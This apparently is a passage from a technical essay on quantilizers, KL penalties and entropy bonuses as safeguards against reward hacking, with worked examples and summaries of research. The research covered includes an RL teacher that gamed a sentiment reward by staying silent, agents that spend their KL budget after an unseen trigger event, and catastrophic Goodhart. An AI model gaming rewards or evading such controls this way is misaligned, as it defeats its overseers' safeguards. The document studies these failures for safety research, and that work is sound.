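Engineers rarely build quantilizers. They usually penalize the KL divergence from a reference policy or stop training when it reaches a limit. A quantilizer also stays close to its base in KL, so one might expect these methods to have a similar effect. Its log-ratio is at most log(1/q), so its KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio, is also at most log(1/q). For q = 0.37, this bound is about 1 nat, the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural.

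Suppose that some harm has probability 0.0001 under the base policy, or 0.01%. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 keeps it below

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.37} \approx 0.00027$$

which is less than 0.03%. Now suppose that the agent may choose any policy within 1 nat of the base. It can raise the harm to a probability x most cheaply by multiplying all the harmful actions by one factor and all the harmless ones by another, so that nothing else about its behavior changes. The limit then becomes

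$$x\log\frac{x}{0.0001} + (1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{0.9999} \;\le\; 1$$

Putting in x = 0.155 gives

$$0.155\times\log 1550 \;+\; 0.845\times\log\frac{0.845}{0.9999} \;\approx\; 1.139 - 0.142 \;=\; 0.997$$

A limit of 1 nat therefore allows the harm about 15% of the time, roughly 1,550 times as often as under the base policy. The quantilizer makes the harm at most 2.7 times as likely as under that policy.

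The divergence permits this because it is an average of logarithms, taken over the agent's own actions. A ratio of 1,550 has a logarithm of only 7.3, and the agent pays it on just 15.5% of its actions. For the same reason, choosing a safer base policy helps much less than one would expect:

| Probability of harm under the base | Quantilizer with q = 0.37 | KL limit of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | at most 2.7% | at most 36% |
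| 0.01% | at most 0.027% | at most 15.5% |
| 0.0001% | at most 0.00027% | at most 9.5% |

From the first row to the last, the probability of harm under the base policy falls by a factor of 10,000. The quantilizer's bound falls by the same factor, but the KL bound falls by a factor of less than four. Keeping a harm that has a 0.01% probability under the base policy below 0.027% would require a KL limit of about 0.0001 nats, which leaves the agent almost no freedom to improve on its base.

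A limit only describes what could happen. If harmful actions score about 7.5b more than all other actions, where b is the penalty weight, and the other actions all score the same, an agent that solves the penalized objective exactly will use the whole nat on the harm. The effect of a KL penalty therefore depends on the size of the reward error, while a quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions. If the cloth made the dirt sensor read 30 instead of 3, the 0.5-quantilizer would still cover it 2% of the time, but a robot with a KL penalty and b = 1 would go from covering it 3.6% of the time to almost always.

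Fixing the penalty weight and clipping the reward gives some protection against rare harm that a limit on the divergence doesn't, provided that training finds the exact KL solution. In that solution, the ratio of the agent's probability to the base's is exp(r(a)/b)/Z. If the engineer clips the reward to between 0 and 3, Z is at least 1, and with b = 1 no ratio can exceed e³ ≈ 20. The agent's expected harm is then at most about 20 times the base's, the same bound as for a 0.05-quantilizer.

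A commenter in an online discussion of quantilizers rejects the usual summary of Taylor's proposal, that the idea is to stay close to a safe policy. The commenter says that language-model training already does that with a KL penalty, and that the important part is the proof that you can't do better than to quantilize if all you know about the true cost is that the base policy's expected cost is bounded. The numbers above support the objection to the usual summary. Two policies can both lie 1 nat from the same base and differ by a factor of more than 500 in how often they do harm, so "close to a safe policy" is too loose a description to be useful. But the optimality result is also about closeness, measured by the largest ratio instead of the average log-ratio, and it depends just as much on a base policy that somebody has good reason to trust.

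### The opponent behind a KL penalty

The KL penalty has an opponent of its own, and its budget explains the weak bound. Brekelmans and colleagues derive it for any reference policy. Let d(a) be the amount by which the opponent lowers the reward of action a, with negative values for increases. Its budget is

$$\sum_a \rho(a)\,e^{d(a)/b} \le 1$$

and for every change within that budget, the agent's average reward satisfies

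$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big[r(a)-d(a)\big] \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

The right-hand side is the penalized objective from the first section, so an agent that maximizes it has the best possible guarantee against this opponent. The proof is the same as for entropy in the last section, with ρ(a)exp(d(a)/b) in place of exp(−u(a)/b).

The opponent does most damage by lowering each reward by b log(π(a)/ρ(a)). This reduces rewards most for the actions whose probability the agent has raised most, but the opponent must in exchange raise rewards for the actions whose probability the agent has lowered. With b = 1 and the operators' policy as reference, the opponent lowers the rewards for covering the sensor by 1.29 points and vacuuming by 0.29, and raises those for mopping by 0.71 and waiting by 1.71. Every action is then worth 1.71 points, so the robot gains nothing by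 changing its policy.

As under a uniform reference, the owner's valuation lies outside the guarantee, because it lowers one reward and raises none. But adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so one can ask how much to add before her valuation fits the budget. The answer is

$$b\log\sum_a \rho(a)\,e^{d(a)/b}$$

where d is 3 for covering the sensor and 0 for everything else. At b = 1, this comes to 0.17 points a minute under the operators' policy and 1.75 under the uniform one. After subtracting it again, the robot anchored to its operators is sure of at least 1.53 points a minute by the owner's valuation, and it actually earns 1.75. The robot anchored to the uniform policy is sure of 0.30 and earns 0.56. The inequality is the same for both. The difference comes from the operators' record, in which covering the sensor is rare, so the opponent can afford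 to lower its reward.

The budget limits how much the opponent can lower an action's reward, though, by keeping d(a) at or below b log(1/ρ(a)). At b = 1, the opponent can take at most 9.2 points from an action with base probability 0.0001. The quantilizer's opponent, with a budget of k = 0.03, can take 300 points from the same action. A KL penalty is the best defense against an opponent who can make rare actions somewhat worse than they look, while a quantilizer is the best defense against one who can make them catastrophic. Brekelmans and colleagues show that a larger penalty weight gives robustness to a stronger opponent but lowers the guaranteed score. At any weight, the limit on d(a) still grows only logarithmically in 1/ρ(a).

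### Why language-model training uses the penalty

The most common use of anchoring today is in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of texts, a reward model learns to predict which text they prefer, and further training raises the language model's score on that reward. The objective includes a KL penalty for diverging from the model as it was before this further training. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) remark that the penalty was popular but the reason for it was not widely understood. They trace the penalty to work on "conservative fine-tuning" from 2017.

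Korbak and colleagues explain the penalty mainly as a way to prevent *distribution collapse*, rather than catastrophes. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward. This would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward, and it is a problem because a language model should produce varied text. In practice, partial collapse makes text repetitive and less fluent, and Korbak and colleagues list reports of it from translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue and code generation.

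An entropy bonus would also prevent a collapse onto one text, but it pulls toward the uniform distribution over texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. A penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the variety that the model learned from human writing. The two reference policies differ much more for a language model than for a robot with four actions.

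Korbak and colleagues then argue that the penalized objective isn't really about maximizing reward. Bayes' rule obtains a posterior by multiplying a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescaling. The solution of the penalized objective has the same form:

$$\underbrace{\pi^*(x)}_{\text{posterior}} \;\propto\; \underbrace{\rho(x)}_{\text{prior}}\;\times\;\underbrace{e^{r(x)/b}}_{\text{evidence}}$$

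The original model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the target of training is the posterior. For example, the robot's operators favor vacuuming over covering the sensor by 60 to 1, and at b = 1 the evidence from the sensor reduces those odds to 22 to 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a weak penalty corresponds to updating on nearly certain evidence, and a strong one to updating only slightly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence again for agents that take many steps, noting that it was already known from older work on control as inference.

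A quantilizer fits the same scheme with a different kind of evidence. Its policy is the operators' distribution conditioned on the evidence that the action is in the top fraction q (apart from the split at the cutoff). An action either meets this condition or doesn't, and the operators' actions meet it with probability q, so conditioning on it can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q. Korbak and colleagues give a similar example, a chatbot that must never curse. Its distribution is the original model's with every text that contains a curse removed, which leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

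Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while methods that minimize a different divergence from a target distribution work about as well without being reinforcement learning. This is persuasive as an account of fluency. It is less clear that an explicit penalty is necessary, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that it often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence.

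The Bayesian view is useful for safety because it separates two kinds of failure: training may fail to reach the posterior, or the posterior may be the wrong target. Reward hacking can be entirely of the second kind. Correctly updating on false evidence leads to false beliefs, and the factor exp(r(x)/b) includes no correction for where the reward model is likely to be mistaken. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy, which language models can learn to exploit. They also say that their view gives little guidance on settings such as the penalty weight, which determines how much to trust the reward.

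"Trusted" also has a weaker meaning here than it did for the robot's operators. Korbak and colleagues start from the fact that the original model sometimes produces offensive, biased or dishonest text, which is why it is trained further. The model can be trusted to write fluent and varied English. That justifies a penalty against collapse, but it isn't evidence that k is small, which a bound on harm requires.

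## The case that closeness to a trusted policy is not enough

The bound on harm for the household robot relied on its operators' own record. Engineers rarely have a trusted policy in that form. They usually have a program trained to imitate people, such as a language model, and they penalize the agent for departing from that program. The most developed objection to anchoring is about using an imitator in place of the people themselves. Other objections are about how large reward errors can get, what people do when a safe agent produces nothing useful, and whether an agent can outperform its base without becoming more dangerous.

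### A learned base is not the trusted policy

Training the learned imitation ρ on the trusted policy τ makes KL(τ‖ρ) small, and the penalty on the agent π keeps KL(π‖ρ) small. The owner wants KL(π‖τ) to be small, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this doesn't follow from the other two being small. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances ensures that two points close to a third are close to each other.

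Suppose the operators never cover the sensor, and a program imitates them perfectly except that it covers the sensor 1% of the time. Then KL(τ‖ρ) is log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats, which makes the program look like an excellent imitator. A robot that copies the program has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the operators, because the robot sometimes does something they never do.

Imitation training heavily penalizes a program for giving almost no probability to something people do, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to something they never do. This matters less if the program only imitates, since an action wrongly given a 1% probability happens only 1% of the time. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. The trouble starts when a second process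 searches for reward among the actions to which the imitator gives small probabilities.

### What a careful imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues argue that more data doesn't solve this. They study a Bayesian imitator, which weights many hypotheses about how people behave by how well each predicted people's past actions. Its starting weights favor simple hypotheses, so one that takes n bits to write as a program starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly.

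Suppose the robot's operators worked for 10,000 minutes and no visitor came. One hypothesis is that they vacuum, mop and wait in the usual proportions. Another is that they do so until the first visitor arrives and then cover the sensor forever. Both hypotheses fit the record equally well, and another 10,000 minutes without a visitor wouldn't distinguish them. If the second takes 10 more bits to write, its weight is 1/1,024 of the first one's. When a visitor finally arrives, the imitator assigns a probability of about 0.1% to covering the sensor from then on.

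A robot that does exactly this diverges from its base policy by about log 1,024 ≈ 6.9 nats, whether it covers the sensor for an hour or for ten years. If it were anchored instead to operators who had an independent 1% chance of covering the sensor each minute, covering it for one hour would produce a divergence of 276 nats.

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues generalizes this example. Let E be an event that has never happened before, and let U be the agent's utility function, which may simply add up its rewards. For every hypothesis about the demonstrators, there is a variant that agrees with it until E occurs and then searches for a plan worth more than v, where v can be any value short of the optimum. The variant's program is longer by at most

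$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\rho(\text{history})) + d$$

bits, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and d is a constant. The imitator therefore gives the plan at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability once E happens, and an agent that follows the plan has

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) \le \Delta\log 2$$

The amount of training data doesn't appear in this bound. More data matters only because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, such as the clock reaching a large round number. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can imitate its base without using any of its budget until a suitable event occurs, then use all of it.

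The theorem shows that near-optimal plans can stay close to the base policy, but it does not show that they are harmful. For that, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that a capable agent could secure near-maximal reward permanently only by taking control of how its reward is determined. They concede that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone building more careful systems. This is only partly convincing, because a neural network that wrongly dismissed the visitor hypothesis would be a safer base policy despite being a less careful reasoner.

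The size of d matters too. Cohen and colleagues call it small, but it includes the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, which probably takes hundreds of bits or more. A budget of 10 or 20 nats would be too small for that, but a long-lived agent could accumulate much more. At 0.0001 nats a minute, a limit that looked almost too strict to be useful in the previous section, a robot accumulates 53 nats, or 76 bits, in a year.

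### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B, without further training, played the student and also served as the teacher's base policy. A second model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

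The experimenters first tried a fixed penalty on KL divergence. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the agent learned nothing. They then built a network that couldn't exceed a limit on KL divergence over the whole conversation, and gradually raised the limit during training to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

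With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student tended to say nothing in return, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. Most of the agent's KL divergence from the base model came in its first few turns. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less consistently.

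GPT-3.5, another language model, compared the transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent. When the experimenters doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A low divergence *per token* therefore gives little assurance about behavior in a long conversation.

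Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they infer that the 10-nat agent is more than 10 nats from the people whom the base model imitates. The case for a gap between the base model and those people depends on this inference, which rests on a guess about the data. Without it, the result could mean only that 10 nats is a loose limit, which would be true even with a perfect base model. The experiment shows that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern and then stay there with little further KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the best plans for getting reward are generally simple.

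### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL penalty but change the imitator to a design from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

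Suppose two models of the robot's operators remain plausible:

| | Vacuum | Mop | Wait | Cover the sensor | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 29% | 10% | 1% | – |
| Model B | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 60% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 5% |

If the true policy is among the plausible models, the imitator ρ never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator τ does. For an agent π, log(π/ρ) is therefore never smaller than log(π/τ), so KL(π‖ρ) is at least KL(π‖τ), and any limit on the first also limits the second. If the demonstrator would never do something, an agent with a finite divergence from the imitator never does it either. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

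The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. In a toy simulation from 2021, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the agent who normally did the job. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of its recommendations.

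But nobody knows how to build this imitator for a realistic problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the plausible set, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic. The imitator's designers must also guess how much initial weight the true policy deserves, because a set that is too narrow may leave that policy out.

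Some reliance on help may be unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm that faces irreparable mistakes must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, the rate of asking can fall to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this positive result to agents that must also earn reward.

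*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes an algorithm that is related to the cautious imitator and works with existing models. It draws an output from one of k models at random, then accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all k. After R failed attempts it gives no answer. Its risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. For example, if s is 3, R is 100, and three of five models each produce a harmful output once in a million, the risk is at most one in 10,000. Even if all the language models are harmless, their likely outputs may overlap too little for the algorithm to answer often. It also wouldn't help much if all the models had learned to give some probability to the same simple behavior, which Cohen and colleagues would expect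 of good imitators.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

A different objection would apply even if the base were perfect. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true utility V plus an error X, and ask how often extreme errors occur under the base policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and *light-tailed* if that chance falls at least as fast as some exponential.

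If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, an agent can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from that policy. Suppose it seeks rare outcomes worth at least t points and reaches one with probability 10/t. This raises its average reward by about 10 points or more. The table gives the KL divergence in nats for two base policies.

| Jackpot t | How often the agent hits it | Cost if the base's chance is 1/t³ | Cost if the base's chance is e⁻ᵗ |
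|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 0.000001% | 0.0000004 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the agent can achieve the same gain with less divergence from the base by seeking a bigger jackpot, because it needs the jackpot less often and bigger jackpots aren't rare enough under the base to offset this. The same gain always takes about 10 nats of divergence by this route if the tail is light. In the formula for the best policy, a heavy tail makes the normalizing sum Z infinite at every penalty weight, so no best policy exists.

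If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to its base can't be much better or worse than the base. Kwa and colleagues call the outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, because the agent gets enormous reward but is simply no more useful than it was before training. Real harm also requires the true utility to have a heavy negative tail. The forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, says that in this case the utility could fall without limit, and that people watching the agent might not be able to tell it from its base, since the two behave identically nearly all the time.

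Clipping the reward blocks the result, because a bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed. But when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, clipping removes differences that matter. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Capping the ratio of probabilities, as a quantilizer does, also blocks the result. Other policies besides the bad ones also score well, and Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty weight would more likely increase both reward and divergence, which might also raise the true utility.

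Light tails are reassuring only if X and V are also independent. If both are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the true utility grows without bound as the penalty weight shrinks. But independence seems to fail in practice. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible texts accurately but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The very highest scores then go mostly to mediocre texts, so selecting harder for reward eventually yields average quality, even though every error is light-tailed and the errors average zero at each level of quality.

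Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. For random strings of tokens, it was unclear whether the larger model's scores were light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence from the base policy by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.026. The search couldn't cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

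The danger may lie outside reward models for short texts. According to the forum version, heavier tails are likely when an agent acts in the world, where it might earn money, exploit errors in a physics simulator or persuade a judge to write down a huge number. One commenter on that post expects utility and error to be about equally heavy-tailed, and concludes that without independence almost any outcome is possible. That seems right about what the theorems can predict, but it is a weak defense of the penalty because it gives no reason to expect the good outcomes.

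Another reply is to replace KL with a stricter measure. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues for the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)} - 1$$

By a standard inequality, a policy's average reward can exceed the base's by at most the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the reward's variance under the base. The jackpot trick therefore fails whenever that variance is finite. Limiting this divergence also makes rare harms harder to reach. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 1.7. An agent free to choose any policy within that limit can raise the probability of a harm from 0.01% under the base to about 1.3%. A KL limit of 1 nat would allow 15.5%, and the quantilizer itself allows at most 0.027%.

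The stricter measure also gives up more reward when the reward is accurate. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust for this by moving between the two divergences for each prompt, based on the estimated tail of the reward. They call a bounded reward heavy-tailed when many responses score near the maximum, so their results don't test the claim about jackpots.

### Safe when the plan does something

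A base policy can have a low average rate of harm because it rarely does anything at all. Suppose an owner asks a model of human planners for a plan to cure a disease, and 999 plans out of 1,000 are vague or useless. Only one plan in 10,000 is harmful, so the base policy looks very safe, but all the harmful plans are among those that would accomplish something. The owner has no use for a vague plan, so she will sample again until she gets one that would accomplish something, and one in ten of those is harmful.

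The base policy therefore has to be safe when we consider only the plans that do something interesting, which is a much stronger requirement than being safe overall. It may be especially hard to meet for ambitious goals, because money, access and control help with so many of them.

The best reply is that the quantilizer's bound already covers this case if the owner counts the resampling. Keeping one plan in 1,000 is the same as setting q to 0.001, and 0.01% divided by 0.001 is 10%. She mistakenly thought she was still using the base policy unchanged. She could also start from a base in which useful plans are common, such as the records of working medical researchers, and check the harm rate among the projects that had large effects. This works only for effects of a size people have already produced.

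### Whether power brings matching danger

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers a quantilizer whose base is a language model asked what a good person would do. A single sample from the base is about as safe and as capable as a person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or solve quantum chemistry, because people rarely do either. Keeping only the best of many samples makes both more likely. The model might imitate a better biologist than any alive today, or a deceptive AI that pretends to be one. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base to the extent that it is more powerful.

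Selecting the best of many samples also takes a lot of computing power. Finding an answer in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples and provides log₂(1/q) bits of selection. Ten bits take about 1,000 samples and twenty bits take about a million, so a developer might do better to use the computing power for a larger model.

A commenter on the post replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't start from an imitator, when the base is safe and the task doesn't require much selection. Nobody, the commenter says, proposed them to make an imitator safer. This answers the complaint about purpose but leaves open how many valuable tasks need so little selection.

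The claim that danger matches power is also too strong. Selection can multiply the probabilities of a solution and a disaster by the same factor, but those probabilities may be very different under the base policy. If the base solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and causes a disaster once in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could solve the problem nearly every time and would cause a disaster at most once in a million. If the base causes a disaster once in 10,000 tries, the bound rises to 10%. The argument is therefore strongest for achievements that are about as rare among people as disasters are.

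Another commenter suggests training the model on its own best outputs, so that its simulation of an ordinary good biologist gradually improves. The post's author doubts this, because a continuous path could lead from an average person to a dangerous system. The proposal limits only how fast the model changes, as does a penalty for departing from an agent's own previous policy.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

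Much of the disagreement depends on quantities that researchers could measure. For the argument of Cohen and colleagues, the important quantity is how often a learned base policy does harm in situations unlike its training data, compared with the people it imitates. Experimenters could put both in the same unfamiliar situations and count the harmful actions. If the rates were similar, the learned policy could substitute for the trusted one in those situations, but if its rate were much higher, a guarantee based on the human record would provide little assurance.

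When harm is rare, measuring its rate by counting takes many samples. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million requires about three million samples, all of them harmless. If a harmful text can be specified in advance, experimenters can compute its probability directly from the language model, without sampling. These measurements would also bear on the arguments about conditional safety and usefulness if experimenters reported the harm rate separately for plans that accomplish something.

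The evidence on heavy tails still lacks a measurement of the error in the reward. Kwa and colleagues measured the reward itself, which is easier because it doesn't require knowing what each output is really worth. To measure the error, people would have to carefully judge the highest-scoring outputs, both for short texts and for agents that act in the world. Those judgments would also show whether large errors fall mostly on bad outputs, which matters even when the tails are light.

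## Whether randomness alone makes harm less likely

The objections in the last section mostly concern a base policy that people trust, perhaps wrongly. An entropy bonus does not require finding such a policy, because its reference is the uniform policy, which anyone can write down. It also stops the agent from taking the highest-scoring option every time, so it makes harm rarer than it would be with a maximizer that would do harm every time. How much rarer depends on the share of available options that are harmful, which in turn depends on how someone listed the options.

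### A hundred plans

Suppose an agent must pick one of 100 plans. Ninety are ordinary and earn a proxy reward of 1, nine are good and earn 3, and one is a harmful exploit that earns 6. A maximizer always picks the exploit. With an entropy bonus and a penalty weight of b = 1, the formula weights each plan by the exponential of its reward, and the weights add up to

$$90e^{1} + 9e^{3} + e^{6} \approx 244.6 + 180.8 + 403.4 = 828.8$$

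The exploit's share is 403.4/828.8, or about 49%.

Now suppose that the people who normally do this work pick an ordinary plan 95% of the time, a good one 4.99% of the time and the exploit 0.01% of the time. With their behavior as the reference, the sum becomes

$$0.95e^{1} + 0.0499e^{3} + 0.0001e^{6} \approx 2.582 + 1.002 + 0.040 = 3.625$$

and the exploit's share falls to about 1.1%.

Lower randomness doesn't explain why the anchored agent is safer. If people spread their choices evenly within each group, its policy has an entropy of 4.46 out of a possible 4.61, while the policy of the agent with the entropy bonus has 2.85. The agent with the bonus ends up less random because its reference policy makes the exploit 100 times more likely than the anchored agent's does, and the reward then concentrates its policy on the exploit.

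With a uniform reference, a larger penalty weight makes the exploit less likely, but cannot bring its probability below 1%. At b = 10, the agent takes the exploit 1.6% of the time. With an infinite weight, it ignores the reward and still takes the exploit 1% of the time, since the exploit is one plan in 100. That rate is only slightly lower than the anchored agent's at b = 1, and the agent with infinite weight picks a good plan just 9% of the time, compared with 28% for the anchored agent.

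### The same exploit, listed ten times

Suppose the exploit is a fraudulent email, and somebody lists it as ten plans that differ only in which account sends the message. The world hasn't changed, but the list now has 109 entries, ten of which earn 6 points. Under the uniform reference at b = 1, the fraud's share rises from 49% to 90%. Under the trusted base, its share stays the same because people still commit the fraud 0.01% of the time in total. The ten variants split that probability, so their combined weight equals the single entry's.

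A quantilizer behaves the same way. With q = 0.1 and a uniform base, it samples from the best ten of the original 100 plans, one of which is the fraud, so it picks the fraud 10% of the time. Splitting the fraud into ten entries lengthens the list to 109. The fraud then fills ten of the 10.9 entries in the top tenth, which raises its probability to about 92%. With the trusted base, the bound from the section on anchoring limits that probability to 0.01% / 0.1 = 0.1%, however many entries the fraud has.

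| How the agent chooses | Uniform, exploit listed once | Uniform, exploit listed ten times | Trusted base, either list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite penalty weight | 1% | 9.2% | 0.01% |
| Penalty weight 1 | 49% | 90% | 1.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10% | 92% | 0.1% |

One can express the effect of duplicates as extra reward. If m copies of a plan each earn r, their combined weight under a uniform reference is

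$$m\,e^{r/b} = e^{(r + b\log m)/b}$$

so listing a plan m times has the same effect as listing it once and adding b log m to its reward. At b = 1, ten copies are worth an extra 2.3 points. The extra amount grows with b, so a designer who raises the penalty weight out of caution also makes the agent more sensitive to how many times each plan appears.

Duplicates can also make fraud less likely. If somebody lists each of the 99 harmless plans ten times and the exploit once, the exploit's share at b = 1 drops to 8.7%. The same agent, with the same reward and the same available actions, commits the fraud 8.7%, 49% or 90% of the time depending on the list.

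The trusted base could have the same problem. If a designer assigned a probability of 0.0001 to each of the ten variants, the fraud would start at 0.1% and end at about 10%. The base's probability for the fraud stays the same only because it comes from how often people commit the fraud at all, which doesn't depend on anyone's list of variants.

### What counts as one option

A commenter in an online discussion of optimization points out that when a quantilizer draws at random from the best fraction of possible world states, the outcome depends on how one divides the world into states. There is no obviously right number of states to list.

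Continuous actions can't be counted, so the chance that a uniformly random policy causes harm depends on which quantity is used to describe the action. Suppose a robot arm can swing at any speed up to 1 meter per second and injures people above 0.9. A policy could be uniform over speed or over kinetic energy, and neither is more uniform than the other. If the arm picks its speed uniformly, it swings dangerously 10% of the time. If it picks its kinetic energy uniformly, it does so 19% of the time, because energy grows with the square of speed.

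Engineers run into the same problem when they use entropy only for exploration. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) built a grid of four rooms. An agent starts in the bottom right corner and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the top left within 100 steps. It can move up, left or down, and it has n actions that all move it right. With n = 35, an agent that picked evenly among its 38 actions would move right 92% of the time and left less than 3%. As n grew, agents trained with soft actor-critic stopped reaching the goal and wandered near the starting corner.

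Baram and colleagues fix this by rewarding the entropy of the next state instead of the action. When each action has only one possible result, the bonus for an action depends on the total probability of all the actions that lead to the same next state, so 35 ways of moving right count as one. To find the duplicates, the agent trains a classifier to guess which action took it from one state to the next, and groups together the actions that could have caused the same step. The modified agent reached the goal. On standard simulated bodies, it learned much better when rewards were sparse and about equally well when they were frequent.

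For the 100 plans, merging the ten fraudulent emails would bring their share back from 90% to 49%. Merging can't lower it further, because it only corrects for double counting and doesn't distinguish harmful plans from harmless ones. Somebody also has to decide when two states are the same. If the agent's record of the world includes the sender's account, using ten accounts leads to ten different states, and the exploit is still counted ten times.

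### Most goals, at any temperature

So far the example has assumed one particular reward. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, instead ask what an agent would do under most of the goals it could have. In their first example, from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can get a cherry or an apple if he goes right. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible assignments, and a maximizer survives under four of them. Whenever death is the best outcome, swapping its utility with that of either fruit gives a goal under which Pac-Man should stay alive.

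This argument hardly uses the fact that the agent maximizes. It needs only that when two outcomes trade utilities, the agent's choice follows the trade. Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if changing its goal can redirect it like this from a set of outcomes A to another set B. More exactly, suppose that every goal θ under which the agent favors A can be rearranged in n ways into goals under which it favors B, and that no two of these rearrangements produce the same goal. Then, among all the rearrangements of any goal,

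$$\#\{\theta : p(B\mid\theta) > p(A\mid\theta)\} \;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta : p(B\mid\theta) < p(A\mid\theta)\}$$

In the Pac-Man example, A is death, B is the two fruits, and n is 2. If survival led to 500 outcomes instead of two, at least 500 times as many rearrangements would favor staying alive as dying.

An agent with an entropy bonus over outcomes is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli call such an agent "Boltzmann-rational". It follows the same formula as in the 100-plan example, with the temperature as b. At a temperature of 1, they get these probabilities:

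| Utility of death | Arrangements | Chance of death | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
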